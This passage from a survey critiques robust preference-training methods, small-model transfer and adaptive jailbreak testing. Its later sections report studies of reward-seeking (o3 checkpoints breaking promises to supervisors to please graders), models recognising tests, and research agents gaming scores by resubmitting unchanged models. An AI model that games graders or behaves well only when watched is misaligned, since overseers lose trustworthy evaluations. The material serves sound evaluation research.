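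The paper describes this as optimising against the worst case, but the formula gives more weight to nearby distributions on which the policy's loss is *low*. This is a sensible way to handle wrong labels, as long as the policy has learned enough to distinguish them from correct ones. It can remove a flipped pair's influence on training, but it can't restore the correct label.

The theorem has a related limitation. For an "ideal" distribution of correctly ranked pairs within a given KL distance of the training data, it bounds the loss by the Dr. DPO loss plus a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. If "loss" means the average DPO loss, this bound can't hold for every distribution within that distance. In the two-pair example, the training data themselves, at distance zero, have an average loss of 0.55, which exceeds the Dr. DPO loss of 0.45 at $\beta' = 1$. The bound does hold for the reweighted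 data that Dr. DPO selects, so it is useful against wrong labels only to the extent that those labels have the highest losses.

Dr. DPO had the highest preference accuracy at every noise level, which supports the method. Its win rates are harder to believe. With 40% of the labels flipped, its win rate was five points higher than with none flipped, while its preference accuracy was more than seven points lower. Random errors in the labels should not improve a model's answers. The rise could be due to chance variation between training runs, or to a change in style that made GPT-4 more likely to choose Dr. DPO's answers. The results table has no error bars, which would help show whether the rise was due to chance.

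### Why real disagreement is different

Random flips spread evenly over a dataset, so correct labels on similar pairs outnumber them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong. If the errors are scattered at random, about nine in ten labels on any subject are still right. But if all 100 concern the dosage of one drug, the overall error rate is still 10%, yet the model may see no correct labels on that subject and will learn the wrong answer as a general rule.

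People also disagree more about some subjects than others. Suppose labellers are unanimous on three quarters of topics and split 60 to 40 on the rest, so that 10% of all labels go against the majority. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, rDPO adjusts the 60% to $(0.6-0.1)/0.8 = 62.5\%$. The right figure is 100% if the minority labels are mistakes and 60% if they are sincere preferences. On the unanimous topics, the same correction gives 112.5%. No probability can reach that, so training keeps raising the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's.

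Disagreement also clusters by person. A small group of crowdworkers produced most of the early HH-RLHF data, so one worker's habit of choosing the more confident answer could have skewed thousands of pairs in the same direction. Flipping labels at random doesn't create a consistent bias like this for the model to learn.

Suppose 20% of labels come from a group with different preferences, and the policy has learned to give the majority's choice a probability of 80%. With $\beta' = 1$, Dr. DPO gives each majority label four times the weight of a minority label, so the minority's labels carry about 6% of the total weight. That helps if the minority labeled carelessly, but not if its members will use the model.

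### Giving the minority more weight

KLDPO, one of the two methods that Xu and colleagues developed for changed preferences, gives more weight to pairs with a high loss, in proportion to $\exp(\ell(u)/\tau)$. In the two-pair example with $\tau = 1$, the pair that fits gets a weight of 0.58 and the one that doesn't gets 1.42, the reverse of Dr. DPO's weights. The minority group's effective share would rise from 20% to 50%.

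Xu and colleagues used much smaller values of $\tau$, between 0.005 and 0.1. At 0.1, a pair whose loss is 0.5 higher than another's gets about 150 times the weight. If the pairs with the highest losses are mislabeled, KLDPO will concentrate training on them. Jian and Yang's tests with flipped labels did not include KLDPO, so they don't show how much this would reduce its performance.

The other method, WDPO, uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the data to turn one distribution into another. Its practical version adds a penalty to the DPO loss:

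$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WDPO}} \approx \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \rho\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_z \ell\|^2}$$

Here $\nabla_z \ell$ measures how sharply the loss changes when the training example $z$ changes slightly, and $\rho$ sets how much shift in the data to allow for. The penalty discourages a policy whose loss would rise sharply if the data were slightly different.

Under the theorem for both methods, errors shrink only with the fourth root of the number of pairs $n$, whereas errors for ordinary DPO shrink with the square root. The theorem assumes log-linear policies and data that remain varied enough under every allowed shift. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could close the gap between the two rates.

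The theorem applies to the exact robust objectives, but the experiments use approximations. WDPO's approximation rests on a result in which the allowed shift $\rho$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the size of the dataset. That suits sampling error, which also shrinks with more data, but not a change in who uses the model, which collecting more labels doesn't reduce.

### What a mixture of two rewards can test

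Xu and colleagues' clearest test used GPT-2 and a dataset of short texts labelled with emotions. A classifier scored each text for anger and fear, and a mixing weight $\alpha$ combined the two scores into one reward:

$$r_\alpha = \alpha\, r_{\text{anger}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{fear}}$$

The models were trained on labels generated with $\alpha = 0.1$, which mostly rewards fear, and tested as $\alpha$ moved towards anger. DPO did best near the training mix and got much worse as the mix changed, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed stable. The pattern was the same when the scores were combined by multiplication, as $r_{\text{anger}}^{\alpha}\, r_{\text{fear}}^{1-\alpha}$.

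This is good evidence about a change in the balance between two known goals. But if both rewards rank answer A above answer B, every mixture of them does too, so the test cannot reverse a preference that both rewards share. No value of $\alpha$ represents a user who wants joyful text. The test also applies the same $\alpha$ to every prompt, whereas a real user might want caution about medicine and bluntness about code.

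Another test included goals that were absent from training. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on pairs of goals from ArmoRM, a reward model with separate scores for qualities such as truthfulness and coherence. They then tested the models on five ArmoRM scores, three of them not used in training. WDPO and KLDPO beat DPO on all five.

One of the training pairs was correctness and helpfulness, which were also among the five test scores. The robust methods scored higher on those two as well, although only the balance between them had changed. Protecting against a shift should normally lower scores slightly when no shift occurs, so part of the gain probably came from something else, perhaps less overfitting. These models trained for four epochs (passes through the data), while in a related test with the same base model, Xu and colleagues found that DPO did best after two. All five scores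 also come from the reward model that supplied the training labels, so the test can't show whether people with different preferences would be happier with the robust models.

Xu and colleagues also report results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following tests. KLDPO raised Llama-3.2-3B's instruction-following score from 0.55 to 0.74. This is a large gain in ability, but the tests don't involve any change in preferences.

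### Three kinds of shift

TPO, Jian and Yang's method, guards separately against changes in the mix of topics, in prompts and in preferences. It gives more weight to groups of examples with high losses, and it makes small adversarial changes to the numerical representation of each prompt. For preferences, it allows each label to flip with a probability of up to $\rho$, which turns the loss on a pair into

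$$\ell_{\text{TPO}}(u) = \ell(u) + \rho\,\max(u, 0)$$

Widening the gap $u$ always lowers DPO's loss. TPO's loss stops falling at $u = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, which is 2.2 for $\rho = 0.1$ and corresponds to 90% confidence in the label. For positive gaps, TPO adds a multiple of $u$ to DPO's loss, whereas rDPO subtracts a multiple of $u$. The signs differ because rDPO is meant to correct for labels that have already been flipped, which calls for more confidence, while TPO is meant to guard against labels that might change later.

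The theorem has the same form as the one for WDPO, except that the error depends on the size of the smallest group. In Jian and Yang's experiment, that group has 3% of the data, so it would have only 300 pairs in a dataset of 10,000.

Jian and Yang chose the three radii, which set how much of each shift to allow for, by accuracy on validation data with no shift. This is fair, because tuning on the test shift would have given TPO information that a developer lacks before release, but it doesn't ensure that the radii are large enough. For the topic test, the shares of six groups changed from 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% to equal shares. That moves 31.7% of the total weight between groups, while the largest radius they tried was 20%. The test distribution was therefore outside the set that TPO optimises for, whichever radius they selected.

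The other shifts were mild. Each prompt was the first four tokens of a text, and the prompt shift replaced at most one word with a synonym. The preference shift changed $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.8, again in a mixture of fear and anger. DPO's accuracy fell only from 86.9% to 82.9% on Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 88.8% to 86.9% on Llama-3.2-1B, so the two mixtures probably rank most answers the same way.

Comparing TPO's lead over DPO with and without a shift helps to separate robustness from general improvement. The table shows this lead in average preference accuracy, in percentage points.

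| Base model | No shift | Topics | Prompts | Preferences | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.1 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 5.2 |

On the Qwen models, TPO's lead grew under every shift, which is what a robust method should achieve. On the Llama models, the lead was about as large without a shift as with one, so TPO seems to have trained a better model there without making it much more robust. Accuracy on the smaller models varied by up to about a point between runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

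WDPO's results also depended on the base model. Under changed preferences, it beat DPO by 1.1 points on Qwen2.5-0.5B but trailed it by 1.6 on Llama-3.2-1B, though its developers had found a consistent advantage on the same emotion dataset. Dr. DPO came last overall on both models, but it trailed DPO by more without a shift than with changed preferences. Its low scores therefore aren't evidence that discounting minority labels backfires when preferences change, although that is plausible. In Jian and Yang's tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Dr. DPO had the best average of four methods, but the gap between first and last was only 0.95 points.

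### A ranking that reverses

Doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO) guards against wrong modelling assumptions. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) start from two estimates a developer has to make. The preference model $\hat g$ predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$ estimates the policy that wrote the answers in the dataset. The developer may not know this policy exactly.

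DRPO estimates how often a new policy $\pi$ would beat the reference policy by averaging the following quantity over labelled pairs $(y_1, y_2)$:

$$\tfrac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y, y_a)\big] + \tfrac12\left(\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} - \frac{\pi(y_2)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right)\big[Z - \hat g(y_1,y_2)\big]$$

$Z$ is 1 if the labeller preferred $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. The first part is the preference model's prediction, and the second corrects that prediction using the model's errors on real labels. Prediction-powered inference corrects a judge's scores in a similar way.

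The estimate approaches the true value if *either* component is right, because the bias depends on the product of their errors. If each is wrong by about 10%, the bias is on the order of 1%. For training, the theorem gives a similar guarantee that the policy will be close to the best available one. The guarantee assumes that the labellers' preferences are the ones that matter, so it doesn't cover flipped labels or a new population of users. In practice, Xu, Ye and colleagues limit the probability ratios to between 0.04 and 2.5 to keep training stable, which the theorem doesn't account for.

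Xu, Ye and colleagues compared DRPO with other methods on two tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and had GPT-4o-mini choose between summaries. DRPO beat Dr. DPO in 72.5% of comparisons and rDPO in 65.0%. For dialogue, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on HH-RLHF and used AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model with the same starting model. After correction for answer length, Dr. DPO won 92.2% of these comparisons, rDPO 86.9% and DRPO 86.4%. Their slides on the same work, *Doubly robust alignment for LLMs*, also report 83.9% for plain DPO.

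DRPO looks clearly better on the summaries, but the AlpacaEval figures imply that Dr. DPO would beat it about 65% of the time if the Bradley-Terry model held. A reader who saw only one of these evaluations would therefore choose a different method depending on which one it was.

Xu, Ye and colleagues have a reasonable explanation. DRPO addresses poor estimates of the reference policy, and the starting model for the summaries was a poor estimate because it had learned from a filtered part of the data. Dr. DPO addresses noisy labels, which HH-RLHF has. The researchers expect DRPO to improve with a preference model that allows for noise.

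The tests can't confirm this because they used different tasks, base models, judges and opponents. They also used different versions of DRPO, with a Bradley-Terry preference model for summarisation and a more general one for dialogue. The summarisation judge also had instructions to favour shorter summaries if they were clear. Running both versions of DRPO on both tasks with the same judge would rule out several of these differences as explanations.

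### The case for controlled shifts

Artificial tests are useful because real changes are hard to separate. A new group of users may differ from the old one in requests, tastes and standards all at once, and nobody knows the correct label for each pair of answers. If a researcher flips 20% of the labels and keeps the prompts and answers the same, any loss of accuracy beyond normal variation between runs must come from the flips. Raising the rate in steps shows how quickly each method gets worse.

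Xu, Ye and colleagues ran a particularly good test of this kind with film reviews. They used a sentiment classifier to define the true preferences, so they could calculate the trained policy's true win rate against its reference, which was 68.1%. They then replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference policy with an untrained one, or both, and estimated the win rate 500 times at each sample size. With one component wrong, the estimate became much more accurate as the data grew. With both wrong, it barely improved after 800 examples. The theorem predicts this difference, and natural data could not have confirmed it as clearly because the true win rate would have been unknown. The test covered only how DRPO evaluates a policy, so it doesn't show how well DRPO trains one.

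Controlled tests can also show that a method works for a reason other than the intended one. Jian and Yang trained versions of TPO with only one of its three protections. When preferences changed, Qwen2.5-0.5B reached 85.0% with only the prompt protection and 83.3% with only the preference protection. The prompt protection may reduce overfitting, which would help under many kinds of shift.

The defence is convincing about cause and effect within the experiment, but it gives no reason to think that real preferences change in the same way as the artificial ones. Researchers could get closer to real changes without giving up much control by training on some annotators' labels and testing on those of others, or by leaving whole topics out of training and testing on them. They would still know what had changed, but real people would have determined how the disagreements cluster. Splitting by annotator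 requires a dataset that records who labelled each pair.

### What "certifiable" safety certifies

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the adjustable safety penalty in Safe RLHF with a fixed one that applies only when the average cost is above a limit $d$:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,\max\big(\mathbb{E}[c] - d,\; 0\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $c$ is the cost, a number between 0 and 1 from a learned cost model. According to the theorem, if $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the reward, the best policy for this objective has an average cost of at most $d + \epsilon$. Its average reward is also at least as high as that of the best policy that keeps strictly to the limit.

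The certificate therefore covers an average, so safe answers can offset harmful ones, as in Safe RLHF. The paper acknowledges that the method enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)". The certificate also requires a perfectly optimised policy and a large enough penalty. If rewards can be as large as 10 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, $\lambda$ must be at least 1,000. The researchers instead chose a moderate value by experiment, without calculating $R_{\max}$, so the theorem doesn't certify the models they trained.

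Even a valid certificate would hold only for one scorer. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe to make their cost model. Of their trained policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, this cost model passed 898, while the Safe RLHF cost model passed only 230. A policy could easily meet a limit on one model's scores and fail it on the other's.

Human comparisons provide better evidence for the method. People compared its answers with Safe RLHF's on 1,172 prompts and found them less harmful on 677 and more harmful on 455, with 40 ties. But of the 898 answers that the new cost model passed, people judged 56 unsafe. At that rate, even if all of a policy's answers passed, about 62 in 1,000 would be unsafe.

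## Whether results on small models carry over to large ones

Researchers who propose robust or risk-aware training methods mostly test them on models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the models that leading companies release. There is fairly good evidence that a method that improves small models also improves larger ones, but much less evidence that a method that outperforms other methods on small models still does so on larger ones.

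### The sizes researchers use

| Method | Parameters of the trained models | Same comparison at more than one size? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-conditioned RLHF | 70M, 2.8B, 8B | Yes |
| RA-RLHF | 117M, 6B | Film reviews only, with one run at 6B |
| Ra-DPO | 774M, 1.4B, 2.8B | Yes, at 1.4B and 2.8B |
| WDPO and KLDPO | GPT-2, 1B, 3B, 8B | Yes, from 1B to 8B |
| TPO | 0.5B, 1B, 3B, 8B | Yes, up to 3B for changed preferences |
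| DRPO | 1B, 1.5B | No, each size had a different task |
| Dr. DPO | 2.8B | Not in its main test with flipped labels |
| RAD | 3B | No |

Liu and colleagues tested risk-conditioned RLHF on the widest range of model sizes, but the scores for their larger models have the unexplained uniform differences described earlier. None of the comparisons across sizes used a grader from outside the training process to count harmful answers.

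TPO has some of the better evidence that its results carry over to larger models. In Jian and Yang's tests on the emotion dataset, its lead over DPO was larger at 3B than at the smaller size in both model families, with and without a shift. Jian and Yang also suggest that larger models gain more from TPO in following instructions. With the best of TPO's three settings at each size, its lead over DPO on the instruction-following test was 1.8 points at 1B, 4.1 at 3B and 4.2 at 8B. With the one non-zero setting they tried at all three sizes, the leads were 1.7, 2.1 and 2.1, so most of the apparent growth comes from picking the best setting at each size.

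### Whether the ranking holds

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared training methods on Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes, using the grade-school maths problems in the GSM8K benchmark. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate correct solutions, while the other methods in the table train it on preferences. IPO and KTO are related to DPO, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and adjusts for answer length. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

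| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

Between 1.5B and 7B, nine of the ten pairs of methods changed order, and SimPO went from last to first.

Much of this reversal comes from formatting, because the scores above count only answers in the expected format. With a more lenient scorer, SimPO's 7B accuracy falls to about 80.9% and SFT's rises to about 80.3%, which cuts SimPO's lead from 9.4 points to 0.6. SimPO still caught up, since it trailed SFT by nearly 16 points at 1.5B, where formatting made little difference. Formatting also explains the dip at 3B, where the model's accuracy before training was 62.9% under the lenient scorer.

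The 7B ranking is also based on effectively one run per method, because a software bug made the repeated runs identical. After fixing the bug, Li reran the experiments at 1.5B and 3B but not at 7B.

In a separate test at 1.5B, Li trained 20 versions of DPO five times each, and no variant beat plain DPO by a statistically significant margin. Two variants designed for robustness led it by about one point. The lack of a significant gain is weak evidence against them, since Li had not added any label errors for them to correct. The test could also have missed sizeable gains, because scores typically varied by about two points between runs. With five runs per method and a correction for 19 comparisons, it would reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more. Li puts the detectable difference at one point, which is hard to reconcile with that much variation.

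Li used each method's default settings, which may suit some sizes better than others. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight methods equally, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each. On general instructions, the methods were statistically similar with Llama 3.2 3B. With Llama 3.1 8B, the four methods that train on the gap between two answers' scores, as DPO does, won 19.0% to 21.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, while the four that raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected one's separately won 13.5% to 17.3%. Mistral 7B showed the same split between the two groups, which an experiment at 3B alone would not have revealed.

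Gorbatovski and colleagues think such differences appear mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty for the model. If the task is too hard, the model has no spare capacity under any method, and if it is easy, every method does well. When the 3B model summarized Reddit posts, for example, all eight methods won between 87.2% and 92.6% of comparisons. The right model size for comparing methods may therefore depend on the task.

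Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. On the same summaries, adjusting $\beta$ raised one method's win rate by 43 points. If a new method is tuned more carefully than the methods it is compared with, it could easily show a lead that equal tuning would remove.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) retuned its baselines for small models because the best settings could be very different from those at 7 and 8 billion parameters. The paper compared methods that use ratings of the answers as well as preference labels, and their ranking still changed with model size. RPO and RIPO did best at 135 million parameters, RDPO was about level with them at 360 million, and RDPO clearly won at 1.7 billion.

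A failure seen in small models can also occur in large ones, even when the ranking of methods changes. The 2024 study of DPO and related methods found over-optimisation at several Pythia sizes, and Mahmoud and colleagues' policies still exploited a weak judge at 32 billion parameters.

### When the benchmark is too easy

A large model that has already had safety training may refuse nearly every request in a benchmark, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. Chittepu and colleagues' 3B model gave unsafe answers to 45% of the BeaverTails test prompts before safety training. On 200 such prompts, a method that halved this rate would cut unsafe answers from 90 to 45. If a larger model starts at 1%, halving the rate would cut unsafe answers from two to one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

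Researchers can make the benchmark harder for large models, but then the small and large models are tested on different prompts. A method might beat its rivals at stopping a small model from answering blunt requests for weapons, but do no better than them at stopping a large model from answering disguised ones. Comparing the two results wouldn't show whether the difference came from the size of the model or from the prompts.

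### When the model recognises the test

A more capable model may also recognise when it is being tested. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but gives harmful answers to 10% of other requests. If it recognises 80% of a benchmark's prompts, its measured harm rate is 2%. A training method that halves the 10% rate lowers the measured rate to 1%. A method that only teaches the model to recognise 95% of the prompts lowers the measured rate to 0.5%, so it scores better without reducing harm in real use.

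Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied the related problem of reward-seeking, in which a model does what it thinks its grader will reward instead of what its developers want. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, because a model that is simply told what the grader rewards may disbelieve it or recognise the set-up. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Any difference in their later behaviour shows how much those beliefs influence the model.

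They applied this to checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
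| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, though more strongly in some than in others. A late checkpoint could look very honest if it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and an ordinary safety score would not show how much of that apparent honesty depended on the belief.

Højmark and colleagues also give hand-picked examples of models recognising this kind of test. In one, GPT-5.5 concluded that a conflict between the grader's wishes and the user's was a test, and wrote the code the user preferred. These examples show that this happens, but not how often.

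The o3 checkpoints differ in how much reinforcement learning they had, not in size, so the study doesn't show that larger models are more prone to this. But it shows a problem that a short DPO run on a 3B model would probably not reveal. A method could pass every test on such a model and still train a more capable one to behave well only when it expects to be graded.

### Automated researchers and transfer

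*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the broadest direct test of transfer. The researchers had AI agents search for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and reward hacking, in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing and testing methods to raise the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's ability in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

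The agents' top-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then applied one leading method per failure to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains on the unseen benchmark remained. The larger models also did better in nearly all conditions under Petri, an automated audit that holds conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues had not used Petri to choose these methods, so it was a fairly independent check.

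This is good evidence that improvements can carry over, at least to moderately sized models of at most about 33 billion parameters (4.7 times 7 billion). It provides no evidence about whether the ranking of methods carries over, because the researchers reran only the chosen method for each failure and compared it with the untrained model. A method that came fifth on the small model might have come first on the large one.

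In experiments on still larger models, agents ran new searches instead of testing the methods found on small ones. Agents worked for a week on a 32B and a 72B model and reduced all ten failures together. In another experiment, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. These agents were optimising the Petri score itself, so the 65% is less independent than the audits of the smaller models, and choosing the best of many noisy results probably inflates it slightly.

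The same caution applies to the comparison with people. The agents' best method beat the best idea from experienced researchers on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas. But each of the 28 researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing results, while the agents' best score came from about 150 scored attempts. Monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts for cheating, and in 26 of those the agent had deliberately exploited the noise by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score.

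Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The later o3 checkpoints focused more on what the grader would reward, so this gap matters for any developer who would apply such a method before reinforcement learning.

### The case for small models

Small models make it practical to repeat experiments. Li's roughly 240 training runs cost about $705, and rerunning them revealed the software bug. Liu and colleagues trained fixed-risk policies for nine levels of $\alpha$ on three tasks, with five runs each, for a total of 135 runs of a single baseline. With Pythia-70M, each run needed only about 13 gigabytes of GPU memory. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study could test hundreds of ideas because each took only half an hour to train. Most university groups couldn't even obtain a frontier model's weights.

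Small models are also enough to test a mechanism that doesn't depend on size, such as rDPO's correction for flipped labels or Qu and colleagues' condition for keeping $\beta$ stable. Some of the theory does depend on size, however. Jian and Yang's guarantee for TPO covers policies built from $d$ fixed features, and its main term has the form

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^\star\| \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}}$$

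where $\hat\theta$ and $\theta^\star$ are the learned and ideal parameters, $n$ is the size of the smallest group in the data, and $\lambda$ measures how much the data vary in their least varied direction. If the overall size of the features stays bounded, $\lambda$ can be no larger than a constant divided by $d$. The bound then grows at least as fast as $d^{3/4}/n^{1/4}$, so doubling the number of features takes at least eight times as much data to keep the same guarantee.

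For models that will run on phones and other small devices, a small-model test is at the right size. For larger models, Li recommends checking methods at the size people will use. Trying every method on a small model and running only the best few on a large one would save money, but it can discard methods that work well at the larger size. In Li's maths experiment, keeping the top three of the five methods at 1.5B would have eliminated DPO and SimPO, the two that did best at 7B.

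## Robustness against an attacker who adapts

Most safety tests of preference-trained models use prompts that existed before the model did. An attacker can also study the model, see which requests it refuses, and keep changing a request until it answers. Security researchers therefore define robustness as the result under the best attack available, so any fixed set of attacks gives only an upper bound on it.

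### What a fixed set of attacks can show

For a harmful request $x$, let $s_a(x)$ be 1 if attack $a$ gets a harmful answer and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a paper tries the attacks in a set $T$, while a real attacker could use any attack in a larger set $A$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{a \in T} s_a(x)\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{a \in A} s_a(x)\Big]$$

The left side is the share of requests on which at least one tested attack succeeds. If that share is 5%, the share on which some possible attack would succeed could be anywhere from 5% to 100%, assuming the judge never counts a failed attack as a success.

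Two methods can rank differently under old attacks and under a better one. Suppose old attacks succeed on 20% of requests against a DPO model and on 5% against a model trained with a new method. These figures are only lower bounds on the success rates an attacker who adapts could reach. A better attack might succeed on 60% of requests against the DPO model and 90% against the other one. The original ranking would still be correct for the old attacks.

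### Goal, access and budget

A threat model defines the attacker's goal, access and budget, which determine which attacks count as available. The goal might be to get any harmful answer, or to get working instructions for a particular crime. Some attackers can only send messages to the AI model, while others have its weights, as anyone can with an open model. The budget might limit the number of requests or the computing time.

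Some attackers have access to the training process instead. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) tests a defence against attackers who interfere with preference training in which the model grades its own answers. A defence that works against this interference is not evidence that the finished model will resist a jailbreak.

Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. They still let a developer keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. A model that withstands an attacker with full access also withstands one with less, but the reverse doesn't hold.

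### The history with image classifiers

In 2017, researchers who proposed defences for image classifiers hardly ever tested them against attacks designed for those defences. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, about a third did so in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Yet all thirteen defences examined in that paper failed under better attacks, and most added no robustness.

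The original tests often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Known techniques were enough to break all thirteen defences, but no single strategy would have worked on every one. The paper concludes that adaptive testing always requires someone to tailor the attack to the defence.

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues proposed rules to address the same weakness. They recommended that researchers state a threat model, attack the complete defence, and keep tuning the attack until further effort stops improving it. Researchers should also test with attacks other than the one they used in training, and release the code and trained model so that others can try to break the defence.

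Some of the rules are checks on the attack itself. A larger budget should raise its success rate, and an attacker with no limits should eventually succeed every time. An attack fitted to the model should also do better than one prepared for a different model. If any of these checks fails, the attack is probably weak, and its failure to break the defence is poor evidence that the defence is robust.

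Much the same has happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent defences. Their attacks had success rates above 90% against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

### Rare failures and repeated tries

An attacker doesn't always need skill. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a request with probability $p$ each time, independently of earlier tries. The chance of at least one harmful answer in $N$ tries is

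$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.1\%$ and 1,000 tries, this is $1 - 0.999^{1000} = 63\%$.

| Chance of harm per answer | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Tail risk and adversarial risk are therefore connected. A training method that makes harmful answers ten times rarer forces this attacker to make about ten times as many attempts. That may be enough if the service blocks an account after 50 suspicious requests, since at $p = 0.1\%$ the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is only about 5%. It helps much less if the attacker runs the model on their own computer.

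The average harm rate isn't enough to calculate this risk, because $p$ differs between requests. Consider two models that both give harmful answers 0.1% of the time. If the first has the same 0.1% chance on every request, 1,000 tries at each will break about 63% of them. If the second always fails on one request in 1,000 and never on the others, repetition leaves the share at 0.1%. An attacker who wants one particular answer would prefer the first model, but one who would accept any harmful answer only has to find a request on which the second model always fails.

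Risk-averse training on the worst answers to each prompt, as in Liu and colleagues' risk-conditioned RLHF, comes closest to addressing an attacker's repeated tries. But their method samples 32 answers per prompt at each training step, and a failure with a probability of 0.1% would appear in only about 3% of these sets of 32.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports both the average attack success rate and the share of harmful behaviours that at least one of several attempts elicited. The second figure can be high even when the first is low. The paper's method trains a model on its own outputs instead of preference pairs. When tested on 159 HarmBench behaviours with an attack that revises its prompts after each reply, safety improved on two models and got worse on three.

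### What the preference papers claim

Most papers on robust preference training, including those on rDPO, Dr. DPO, WDPO, KLDPO and DRPO, make no claim about attackers. TPO does make small adversarial changes to its prompts during training, but it does so to protect against shifts in the data.

A few papers describe tests with fixed prompts in security terms. Chaudhary and colleagues write that RA-RLHF is meant to reduce toxic text "even with challenging or adversarial prompts". Their test prompts came from existing datasets and were not chosen to defeat the trained model. In their introduction, they describe the problem as a minority of users who send negative or toxic prompts, so they probably use "adversarial" to mean harsh. The tests are suitable for studying harsh prompts, but they provide no evidence about a user who changes the prompt after seeing the answer.

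In the RAD paper, Chittepu and colleagues describe HarmBench as containing "adversarially constructed harmful prompts". They used the prompts as a fixed held-out set and concluded that giving more weight to the worst costs makes a model more robust to distributional shift. A fixed set is suited to testing robustness of that kind, however small the lead over Safe RLHF was. Other researchers start their attacks from HarmBench's requests, so a score on the unmodified requests is closer to a baseline than to a measure of resistance to attack.

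The most misleading term is "attack success rate". Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, propose ShaPO, which trains against the worst small change to a selected set of the model's own parameters:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\epsilon_S\| \le \rho} \; \mathcal{L}(\theta + \epsilon_S)$$

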